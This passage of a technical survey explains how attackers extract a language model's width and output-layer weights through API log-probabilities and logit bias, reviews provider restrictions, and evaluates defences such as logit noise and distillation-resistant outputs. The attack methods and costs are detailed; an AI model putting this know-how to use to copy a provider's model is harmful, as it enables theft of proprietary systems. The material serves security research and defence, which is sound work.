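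The remaining rotation is beyond the reach of any query. Turn every row of the toy model's W by 90 degrees, so that "mat" goes from (1.5, 1) to (−1, 1.5), and turn the hidden vector for prompt A from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The logit of "mat" is still 4. Carlini and colleagues proved that the rest of a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, can always be adjusted to match. The hidden vector is a sum of contributions from the layers, so one can rotate what each layer writes and undo the rotation in the weights with which each layer reads. Normalisation doesn't interfere, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. The result is a second model with different weights and the same answer to every prompt. (This argument fails for a general change of coordinates that alters lengths, which is why the ellipsoid can rule those out.)

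Information from outside the API might still identify the rotation. Companies often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and very few rotations would give every entry of W a value that so few bits can represent. Carlini and colleagues suggest searching for the one that does, but they did not attempt it. The general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method for solving it is known.

Even fitting the ellipsoid is impractical for large models, because it takes roughly d²/2 full outputs, whereas the linear attack needs only d. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, priced the outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 rates.

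| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Price of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at gpt-4-turbo's prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The computation is a bigger obstacle than the price because its running time grows with the sixth power of the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fit for up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn against taking the figure literally. They recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters and a width of 64, and Carlini and colleagues did the same for one with 14 million parameters. For commercial models, the full d-by-d ambiguity remains.

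A caller can tell with little extra work whether the model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the hidden vector's entries, which removes one dimension. If the caller subtracts the average output from all the outputs before the decomposition, the measured width falls by one for a LayerNorm model and stays the same for an RMSNorm model. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in OpenAI's ada and babbage.

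### OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models. They used the method in which the model repeats one token, and they deleted the data afterwards.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
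| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo, which was still in use. The researchers extracted the full output layer only from ada and babbage, for $16 in total, to keep the other models' weights secure. The error against the true weights, with the best choice of G, was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage.

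Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation. The singular values of their nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers nevertheless estimated the true width at 4,096, arguing that designers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs can only raise the apparent width. About 504 corrupted outputs would make a model of width 4,096 look like one of 4,600.

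That last step is a guess, because a model's width need not be a power of two. Among the models that Carlini and colleagues discuss, babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. Finlayson and colleagues themselves used 4,650 as an upper limit in their 2025 paper, but a model that leaves some dimensions unused can be wider than the measurement indicates. The measurement does show that the width was around four or five thousand, not ten thousand or more.

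### What the caller gains

A model's width is a clue to its total size. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that most known models of width 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. This is a loose estimate, and the total could be much larger if gpt-3.5-turbo was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

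The image also works as a signature of the model. Finlayson and colleagues took one output from a checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and tested whether it could be written as a combination of outputs from each of several checkpoints. It fitted the image of the checkpoint that produced it, but not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after. A customer can use this to monitor a provider. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the inner layers. If the image changes too, the output layer has changed, as it would after full retraining. The test can also expose a company that resells an open model under another name, unless the company has retrained it slightly to escape detection.

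Anyone who has extracted the image can forge this linear signature by making up outputs that lie in it. The ellipsoid gives a stronger signature. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) took outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, and forged the linear signature by moving each output into the other models' images. They then measured how far each output lay from each model's ellipsoid. The ellipsoid of the model that had produced the output was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude. This check requires the final layer's true parameters, so the provider or a trusted auditor can run it, but in practice an ordinary API customer cannot.

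The stolen layer is a small share of the model. Llama 3 70B, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 8,192, so its output layer has 128,256 × 8,192 = 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of 70 billion. The share depends on the size of the vocabulary relative to the rest of the network.

| Model | Vocabulary | Width | Parameters in W | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 50,304 | 512 | 26 million | 37% |
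| LLaMA 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | 1.9% |
| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 262 million | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 8,192 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |

The unknown matrix G reduces this only slightly. For Llama 3 70B, G has 67 million entries, about 6% as many as W.

A more serious limitation is that the output layer needs a hidden vector as input, and the other 98.5% of the model computes that vector. For a prompt already sent to the API, the caller can use the stolen layer to recover the hidden vector, in the caller's coordinates. That is more than the provider meant to reveal, and a student model can use both the layer and the vectors. For a new prompt, the caller has to query the API again.

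### Why the attack stops at one layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the next layer down. The output layer is the only part of the network whose effect on the logits is purely linear. Each layer below it applies non-linear functions, which the rank lemma does not cover.

Khilar argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle, because very different inner layers can produce exactly the same outputs. In one of the toy networks, the inner layer's first matrix has 2,048 weights, arranged as 32 rows of 64, but the vectors that reach it occupy only 8 of the 64 dimensions. Changing how the matrix acts on the other 56 has no effect on any output, so queries cannot determine 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the matrix's 2,048 degrees of freedom, or 87.5%. Khilar also widened the inner layer from 32 units to 34 by adding two units that cancel each other out, and the outputs didn't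 change.

These examples show that a caller cannot recover the original weights, but they don't rule out a working copy, which could use any set of weights that gives the same outputs. The hidden 87.5% doesn't affect those outputs. The figure also depends on the toy network's inputs being confined to 8 of 64 dimensions, and Khilar leaves open whether a comparable result holds for realistic architectures. The obstacle to a working copy is still the one Carlini and colleagues identified, that nobody has a method for solving the non-linear layers from the model's outputs.

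### Attacks on isolated feed-forward blocks

Two papers from August 2026 recover inner layers, but they assume access that no text API offers. Both describe attacks on the feed-forward block, the part of each transformer layer that processes each position's vector separately. These blocks hold a large fraction of a transformer's parameters.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied blocks of the form

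g(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where φ is a smooth non-linear function. The attacker feeds in a chosen vector x, shifts it slightly in many directions, and uses the changes in the output to estimate the curvature of g. For every output coordinate, the curvature is a weighted sum of the same matrices wwᵀ, one for each row w of W₁. Only the weights in the sum differ. Comparing several such sums lets the attacker separate out the rows, apart from their order, sign and length.

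They tested this on small image classifiers with a block input of 64 numbers and 128 rows in W₁. With 8,193 queries, they recovered between 87% and 91% of the rows to within about 26 degrees of the true direction, depending on which function φ the model used. They then fitted the block's remaining parameters with 12,000 more queries and replaced the original block with the copy, leaving all the classifier's other layers unchanged. The classifier gave the same answer as before on 93% to 95% of test images.

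Many current language models use more complicated blocks, which multiply the input by two matrices, pass one result through a non-linear function and multiply it by the other. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) extended the approach to this design by also comparing the block's outputs for x and −x. Shi and Fu took blocks from six open models, including Qwen3-0.6B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. In six Qwen layers, they recovered the part of the block that produces 128 of its 1,024 outputs, with a typical error below 0.001%. For three of those layers, the full procedure took about 28 million queries per layer.

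Those Qwen results depend on 64-bit arithmetic, which preserves the tiny differences between outputs that the method measures. Qwen's weights are in BF16, a 16-bit format. When Shi and Fu ran one block in BF16 and attacked a section of it that takes 192 of the 1,024 inputs, the typical error rose to 4.6%, and only 2.19% of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly. At least one recovered row pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that of the original.

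However, lower precision is not a reliable defence. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding the block's outputs to four decimal places ruined their attack at its usual settings. When they made the shifts in x thirty times larger, the recovery was about as good as without rounding.

Access is the harder condition to meet. In both attacks, the attacker chooses every number in the block's input and reads every number in its output. An API customer can choose only tokens, which earlier layers turn into vectors the customer can't see or control. The customer also sees the block's output only after the model has added it to the contributions of all the other layers and normalised the sum. Shi and Fu state that their experiments are not an attack on a model API, and that recovering a block's responses from the model's final outputs is an unsolved problem. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that their kind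 of access could arise where a company splits a model across machines and one block can be called separately.

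## What providers expose and what they have removed

The attacks of early 2024 needed an API that returned log-probabilities computed after adding the caller's logit bias. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. It has since removed log-probabilities from its most capable models, though some of its cheaper current models still return them.

### OpenAI's API up to March 2024

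OpenAI's older completions API had a setting called echo, which returned the caller's prompt together with the reply. With log-probabilities also switched on, callers could get the model's probabilities for any text they put in the prompt. OpenAI stopped allowing this combination in 2023.

The newer chat API started without log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI added them on 15 December 2023 through two parameters. The logprobs parameter returns the log-probability of each token the model writes, and top_logprobs adds the most likely alternatives at each position. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial published five days later, gives the maximum number of alternatives as 5.

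OpenAI next stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities its API returned. The changelog omits this change, and the evidence for its date comes from customers on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user had been setting the bias of certain tokens to 100 so that the returned list would contain only those tokens. The user found that the bias still influenced which token the model wrote but no longer altered the returned numbers, and dated the change to 3 March 2024. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, placed it at about 4 March and noticed that the API now returned up to 20 alternatives instead of 5. The chat API's current reference page also gives the maximum as 20.

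In the toy model, adding 6 to the logit of "moon" used to produce a list with "moon" at −0.45 and "mat" at −1.45. After the change, the model would still usually write "moon", but the list would show "mat" at −0.44 and "sofa" at −1.44, as if there were no bias. The caller also would not learn the log-probability of "moon" when the model writes it, because OpenAI returns −9999 for a written token outside the 20 most likely.

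Callers could no longer recover log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but they received 15 more tokens at each position. That may have been a good trade for someone collecting data to train a student model, because the 2024 methods needed many requests per position, while an ordinary reply includes the 20 most likely tokens at every position.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which writes a long hidden chain of working before it answers. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a developer moved an application from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, had to remove the log-probability parameter, and started the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* Users in the thread report that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had offered log-probabilities since September 2024.

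Log-probabilities became partly available again with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 13 November 2025. The model's reasoning effort was set by default to "none", which meant it answered without hidden reasoning. The release entry does not mention log-probabilities, but customers found that they worked.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, now states that callers must remove the log-probability parameters when the reasoning effort is anything other than "none". They must also remove temperature and top_p, which control sampling. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do support it.

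Because of this condition, customers can lose access to log-probabilities through an ordinary upgrade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later at the same basic price, but a customer who switches to the newer model loses log-probabilities. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer without hidden reasoning and return log-probabilities with no such condition, but OpenAI has announced that it will shut both down on 14 January 2027.

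The remaining log-probability access is cheap. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at $0.50 per million output tokens and GPT-6 Sol at $10. At those prices, 100 million positions of text generated by the model would cost $50 from Luna or $1,000 from Sol, plus the cost of the prompts. Each position would come with 20 log-probabilities if the API returns its documented maximum. The 2024 method of getting the 100 most likely tokens would have cost about $10,000 for the same number of positions, even with very short prompts. The current access gives fewer tokens per position and covers only replies written without reasoning, which may be worse than those the same model writes with reasoning.

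### Errors, rounding and a bias with no effect

Customers have also found limits that the documentation doesn't describe. In March 2026, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models at reasoning effort "none". GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, and any request for more caused a server error.

This looks more like a fault than a policy. When OpenAI refuses log-probabilities on purpose, its API returns an explicit message, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". These requests instead returned a general error with advice to try again. A later test in the same thread obtained all 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, although requests to GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

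A second complaint concerns precision. The thread *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all* shows GPT-4o returning log-probabilities such as −19.75, −21.125 and −24.875, all multiples of one eighth. The sample outputs in OpenAI's own tutorial show the same spacing. After "My least favorite TV show is", the tutorial lists three candidates from GPT-4o mini at −0.479, −1.729 and −2.979, which are 1.25 apart, and the other gaps between candidates are also multiples of one eighth.

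The likely cause is that the model computes its logits in BF16, whose values between 16 and 32 are one eighth apart. Rounding to the nearest eighth shifts a logit by at most 0.0625. If the errors are random, they add less than 0.001 nats to the KL divergence, which is too little to matter when training a student. The rounding matters more to an attacker who wants to measure fine differences between logits.

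In the same thread, the original poster reports that logit bias had stopped affecting even the text. With a bias of 100 on "Yes" and −100 on "No", GPT-4o still answered "No" when asked whether a carrot is a fruit. Other GPT-4o and GPT-4 models gave similar results. However, a participant who used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud had seen a bias of −10 work the month before. According to a later post in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, bias works on the chat API only if the caller sets neither temperature nor top_p.

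The carrot test had set both to 0.0001. The API may add the bias after dividing the logits by the temperature, which would explain the result, but this is unconfirmed. In one of the thread's printed results, "No" led "Yes" by 19.75. Dividing by 0.0001 turns that lead into 197,500, which a combined bias of 200 is too small to reverse. Adding the bias at that stage would also disrupt the text-only search for logits, which sets the temperature to zero.

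Some forum users call the returned values "fake". They believe that OpenAI computes them separately from the probabilities it samples from, and that it leaves out special tokens such as the one that starts a function call. The claim about separate computation is consistent with the API's behaviour since March 2024, because the returned values ignore the logit bias that sampling applies. *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all* includes a printout with an end marker among GPT-4o's four most likely tokens, so the claim about special tokens is doubtful as a general rule. If OpenAI does hide some special tokens, the visible probabilities are slightly too high wherever the model might have stopped or called a tool.

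### Access by provider

In 2025, Google documented up to 20 log-probabilities per position for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. It documented the same setting for its separate Gemini API but did not enable it for every model. Anthropic's and Mistral's APIs offered neither log-probabilities nor logit bias. xAI allowed up to eight log-probabilities per position. DeepSeek allowed 20 on its chat model but returned an error for the same request to its reasoning model.

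| Provider and models | Log-probabilities | Maximum k | Logit bias | Conditions | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Yes | 20 | Text only; users report failures | Shutdown on 14 January 2027 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | 20 (API-wide limit) | In the API reference; support varies by model | Reasoning effort "none" | November 2026 |
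| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – | In the API reference; support varies by model | – | November 2026 |
| Google: Gemini on Vertex AI | Yes | 20 | No | Varies by model | 2025 |
| Google: Gemini API | Some models | 20 | No | Varies by model | 2025 |
| Anthropic | No | – | No | – | 2025 |
| xAI | Yes | 8 | No | Varies by model | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 20 | No | Chat model only | 2025 |
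| Mistral | No | – | No | – | 2025 |

The entries for 2025 may be out of date, since OpenAI changed its rules several times in 2026. OpenAI's guide does not cover its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which the company announced in November 2026 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Companies that host open-weight models have little reason to limit access to log-probabilities, since anyone can download the models. Several hosted APIs in the list by Cohen and colleagues document logit bias. A customer who needs more access than a host allows can run the same model on rented hardware and read every logit, so partial access is mainly a problem for people who want to copy closed models.

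On OpenAI's chat API, switching on log-probabilities returns only the value of the decoded token, the one the model wrote. The caller must set a second parameter to receive alternatives. OpenAI documents a maximum of 20, and forum users report getting up to that many on some models. Google, xAI and DeepSeek also documented lists of alternatives in 2025. During the errors of March 2026, callers of the affected OpenAI models could get little more than the decoded token's value. The NightVision paper of July 2026 states that most providers return a value only for the decoded token, which is a fair description of a basic request but understates what a caller can obtain.

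### Which restrictions were about extraction

Only the changes OpenAI and Google made after Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack are known to be linked to extraction. The dates in the forum reports fit that account. OpenAI has not publicly explained why it raised the number of alternatives from 5 to 20, but it may have wanted to compensate customers who had used logit bias to inspect particular tokens.

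OpenAI has given no public reason for ending echo with log-probabilities. The change came before the 2024 papers, so the attacks they describe cannot have prompted it, although OpenAI may already have been worried about imitation in general.

Providers have not publicly explained why they withhold log-probabilities for reasoning models. Some forum users assume that OpenAI wants to prevent model theft, but this seems to be at most part of the explanation. OpenAI withdraws temperature and top_p along with log-probabilities, and those settings return no internal numbers. DeepSeek also refused log-probabilities for its reasoning model, even though it had already published that model's weights. A technical reason is plausible in both cases. The probabilities of a final answer depend on the hidden reasoning before it, so they do not show how likely the model was to reach that answer by another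 line of reasoning. For example, the last word may have a 99% probability only because the hidden reasoning already contained the answer.

OpenAI supports distillation within its own service. In October 2024 it launched a platform for fine-tuning cheaper models on the outputs of a larger one, and its chat API can store replies for that purpose.

### What other customers lose

Most people request log-probabilities for purposes other than copying a model. OpenAI's tutorial suggested several, starting with classification. In its example, GPT-4o mini sorts news headlines into technology, politics, sports and art. The model gives its labels for the first two headlines a probability of almost 100%. For the third, about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it gives 97% to art and 1% to sports. The three labels alone would look equally certain, but with the probabilities a developer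 can accept the clear cases automatically and send the rest to a person.

Applications can also use log-probabilities to judge whether an answer has enough support. An application that looks up documents before answering can ask the model whether the retrieved text is sufficient and use the probability of "True" as a score. The developer who moved to GPT-5 mini had used log-probabilities to measure confidence in answers of this kind, and asked on the forum for a substitute. An application could instead repeat the question and count the answers, but this would multiply the cost.

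OpenAI's tutorial concludes that these scores measure the model's certainty, not whether it is right, and advises developers to test their thresholds on their own task. In the tutorial's example, the model was asked whether a short biography of Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer four questions. It assigned more than 99% probability to each verdict, including those on two questions that the text covered only in part. Developers who have checked the scores against known answers lose something useful when a provider removes them, though losing badly calibrated scores does little harm.

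The March 2024 change also affected people who need the probability of a particular word. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer wanted the values for a fixed set of labels, such as "Arts" and "Sports". Before the change, a large bias could bring every label into the returned list. Now the API returns a label's value only if the label is among the 20 most likely tokens, and fragments such as "S" and "Sp" take up some of those places. This often works for a handful of labels, but a list of 20 tokens cannot include all the labels of a classifier with fifty categories.

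Besides banning or forcing a word, a developer can use logit bias to restrict the answer to "Yes" or "No", or to correct a classifier that chooses one category too often. OpenAI later added Structured Outputs (August 2024), which makes a reply follow a format the developer defines, including a fixed list of permitted answers. It also added the Decisions API (October 2026), which returns typed answers from GPT-6 Luna. Both cover some of these uses, but neither replaces a small bias that shifts borderline cases from one category to another.

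Log-probabilities can also help customers detect when a provider has silently changed a model, which may matter to a business that has tested its product against one version. OpenAI used to offer a simpler signal, a "system fingerprint" returned with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. Its reference page now marks that field as deprecated, along with the seed setting that customers used to make replies repeatable.

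A customer can still send the same prompt every day and compare the 20 returned values. A large shift shows that something has changed, but a small one may only reflect slight differences between copies of the model. The 20 values can't show what kind of change occurred. Finlayson and colleagues' image test can identify it, but the test needs thousands of values per position, which OpenAI's API no longer returns.

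Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers could treat what their methods reveal as a feature instead of a flaw, because customers could verify which model they are paying for and providers could prove that they had kept their promises. The methods also reveal less than the term "model stealing" suggests, since most of a large model stays hidden.

The argument for access to full distributions is strongest for auditing, which needs a few thousand of them at the start and then a few for each check. It is weaker as a case for unlimited access, because the same data could be used to build a training corpus, and a provider cannot tell from a single request which use is intended. A provider could instead announce every change to its model, but customers would then have to trust the company they want to check.

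## Defences against extraction and what still leaks

Carlini and colleagues suggested several defences to hide a model's output layer and width, and OpenAI chose one of them when it made its log-probabilities ignore logit bias. None of these defences stops a customer from training a student model on the replies. Defences against that kind of copying have to change the replies themselves, and they usually inconvenience ordinary users more.

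### Restricting what a request can do

Removing logit bias would stop all the attacks of 2023 and 2024, because each relies on raising or lowering the logits of chosen tokens. But developers would lose its ordinary uses and a way to steer a model without fine-tuning it.

A block-list, which lets callers ban tokens but not adjust them, would keep one common use of logit bias. Carlini and colleagues say that it would still prevent their attack. This is true only if the API computes its log-probabilities before it applies the ban. Otherwise, a ban acts like the earlier bias of −1 made infinitely large, and it reveals the probability of the banned token t:

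p_t = 1 − exp(y_top − y′_top)

In the toy model, banning "roof" raises the log-probability of "mat" from −0.4445 to −0.4121, and a caller can use that change to calculate the true probability of "roof", 0.032. If the API returned no log-probabilities, a caller could still ban the top token, see which token replaced it, and repeat. That would reveal the order of the tokens but not the gaps between their log-probabilities.

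A provider could also offer both features but refuse any request that uses them together. The text-only search would still work, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is about ten times cheaper when the two features can be combined.

Limiting the number of biased requests per prompt can hinder the attack, which needs at least d logits for each prompt, where d is the model's width. If d is 4,096 and each reply gives five log-probabilities, a limit of 819 requests would keep a caller just short of the logits needed. However, a provider that based the limit on its model's real width would reveal that width. The provider would also have to record every prompt and pool the records across customers, since an attacker could open many accounts. These pooled records would put other customers' privacy at risk. The limit does little against distillation, because collecting the 100 most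 likely tokens takes only 20 requests per prompt.

Providers can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes systems that alter replies only when a customer's queries look suspicious. But Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade such detectors. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek routed queries through third parties to avoid detection, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Jiang points out in *DistillGuard* (2026) that a distillation query looks the same to the provider as a legitimate one.

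### Changing or disguising the last layer

The output layer leaks because the logits are a linear function of only d numbers. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting this layer into two, with a non-linear function in between, and making the vector between the two layers longer than the vocabulary. The logits would then no longer be confined to d dimensions. With a vocabulary of 100,000, however, the second layer would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with 410 million for an ordinary output layer of width 4,096.

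Making the model look wider than it is takes far fewer resources. Carlini and colleagues added 256 columns to the output layer of GPT-2 Small and filled the matching places in the hidden vector with random numbers. The new columns' weights were small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, but the model appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. If the random numbers change with every request, a caller can remove most of the false signal by repeating each request and averaging the results. The provider would therefore need to use the same numbers whenever a prompt recurs.

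### Adding noise to the logits

Khilar tested a simpler defence, adding independent random noise to every logit, on a toy network with a width of 64. The logits had a typical size of about 1.

| Size of the noise | Measured width | 64th singular value divided by the 65th | Error in the recovered output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.0003 |
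| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

The error in the output layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the measured width was correct every time, even when the noise was as large as the logits. The signal remains detectable because it is concentrated in 64 directions, while the noise is spread over as many directions as there are tokens.

Noise hides the width of a real model better than that of the toy network. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, attacked Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, after adding a fixed amount to a random half of its logits. When they added 0.1, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. At 0.5 the curve only bent, and at 1.0 it showed no visible sign of the width. The likely reason is that some directions in a trained model are very faint, so noise hides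 them first, while the toy network probably used all 64 about equally.

If the noise is different each time, a caller can average it out by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Boyle and colleagues found that this began to defeat the defence at around 40 repeats. They therefore computed the noise from the model's last hidden vector and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise and averaging has no effect. Computing it from the last few tokens of the prompt, as some text watermarking methods do, would be unsafe, because a caller could end every prompt with the same tokens and get identical noise each time. Identical noise adds at most one dimension to the space spanned by the outputs.

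All the defences in the next table hid the width from every attack they tried. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Change to Mistral-7B's logits | MMLU score | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0 |
| Add 1 to a quarter of them | 54.6% | 0.09 |
| Add random noise of size 1 to a quarter of them | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| Add 2 to half of them | 49.3% | 0.38 |
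| Add 3 to a tenth of them | 44.8% | 0.59 |
| Softplus, then random noise of size 1 on a quarter of them | 56.6% | 3.27 |

Boyle and colleagues recommend the last method. It multiplies the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4, applies the softplus function, log(1 + exp(z)), and then adds noise. The first two steps keep the tokens in the same order, which explains the good MMLU score, but the probabilities are badly wrong. Multiplying the logits increases the lead of the most likely tokens, while the softplus adds 1 to every token's exponential in the softmax sum. In the toy model, the softplus alone would only raise "moon" from 0.004 to 0.015, but across 32,000 tokens these additions can take up a large share of the probability.

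Customers could no longer use the log-probabilities to measure confidence, and text sampled at an ordinary temperature would probably be worse too. Boyle and colleagues tested text quality at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the top token, so their test would miss most of this damage.

### NightVision: one log-probability at a time

An API can leak its model's width even if it offers no logit bias and returns only the log-probability of each token it outputs. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called NightVision that needs only this access to estimate the width. NightVision also uses response times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of parameters.

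The caller starts with thousands of prompts for which the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens, so that repeated requests produce many different ones. Each reply gives the log-probability of one token. After up to a million samples per prompt, the caller keeps a set of prompts and a set of tokens such that every token has appeared at least once after every prompt. Their log-probabilities form a complete matrix, with one row per prompt and one column per token. If the matrix has more than d rows and more than d columns, its singular values reveal d in the same way as those of full outputs. The singular values drop less sharply than they do with full outputs, so Ellis and colleagues find the point where their curve bends most and round it to a multiple of 128.

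For the timing measurements, the caller sends long prompts and asks for very short replies, so the model spends most of its time reading the prompt. The response time is then roughly

T ≈ β L ℓ² d + α

where L is the number of layers and ℓ is the length of the prompt. The caller estimates the constants α and β from open models, inserts the estimate of d and solves for L.

To estimate the total size, the caller assumes the model is built like Llama 3 8B, with about 13d² parameters per layer, where d is the width. With a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, that comes to 7.0 billion parameters. The input and output layers add 1.05 billion for a vocabulary of 128,256, for a correct total of about 8 billion.

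Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23% on average, and by 9% for mixture-of-experts models. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve, while the worst errors were between 49% and 64%. If the caller already knows the true width, the average error for models with at least 3 billion parameters was about 53% for both depth and parameter count. With the estimated width, the errors for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters were about 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. An error of 65% would put an 8-billion-parameter model at about 3 billion or 13 billion.

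The attack typically needs about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens and costs 12 to 190 times as much as Carlini and colleagues' method with one log-probability and a bias of −1. That many tokens would cost $200,000 at GPT-6 Luna's launch price of $0.50 per million output tokens, and $4 million at GPT-6 Sol's price of $10. The actual cost would be lower because nearly all the tokens are input, which providers usually charge less for. By comparison, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 in early 2024 cost $800.

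NightVision needs thousands of true log-probabilities per prompt, so it would probably fail on OpenAI's chat API, which gives them only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Ellis and colleagues tested it on open models that they ran themselves, where every sampled token came with its true log-probability. Other providers could adopt OpenAI's rule with little effect on their customers. An attacker could then learn only the product of depth and width from response times, and the timing method has not been tested under the varied conditions of commercial services.

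A model's size can also leak through its text. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Li, also from 2026, that estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure factual questions the model answers correctly. Restricting log-probabilities has no effect on this method.

### Returning probabilities that mislead a student

Hiding a model's architecture does not protect its behaviour. For example, a student model can learn to imitate the model's answers without knowing its width, and knowing the width would not help it do so.

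Attempts to protect a model's behaviour from being copied began with image classifiers. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced the "nasty teacher", a classifier trained to be nearly as accurate as a normal one while giving the wrong classes misleading probabilities. Students trained on its outputs did much worse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, argued that the damage came mainly from sparsity, meaning only a few classes kept a noticeable probability. Their "stingy teacher" keeps the logits of the top few classes and sets the rest to minus infinity. It needs no retraining and harmed students more than the nasty teacher did. The top answer stays the same, so users lose only the accuracy of the probabilities.

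In the toy model, a stingy teacher that kept two tokens would return 0.731 for "mat" and 0.269 for "sofa". An ordinary top-2 API returns the true values, so the caller can allow for the missing tail mass. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proved that students that ignore this missing mass learn a biased distribution. But returning fewer probabilities does not always harm a student. Jagielski and colleagues' image classifiers learned about as well from the top five probabilities as from all 1,000.

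Attackers can also repair distorted outputs. *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022) recovered useful knowledge from nasty teachers by transforming their logits before training the student. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) tested a milder defence for language models, which raises only the top token's logit to hide where the model is uncertain. Performance stayed within 3% of normal in most settings, but an attacker could get around the defence by sending many queries and estimating the probabilities from the replies.

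Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply a language model's logits by a matrix before returning them, in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. They train the matrix to keep the correct next token likely and to push a stand-in student's updates in the wrong direction. The largest effect was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where one student's score fell from 62.9% to 51.0%.

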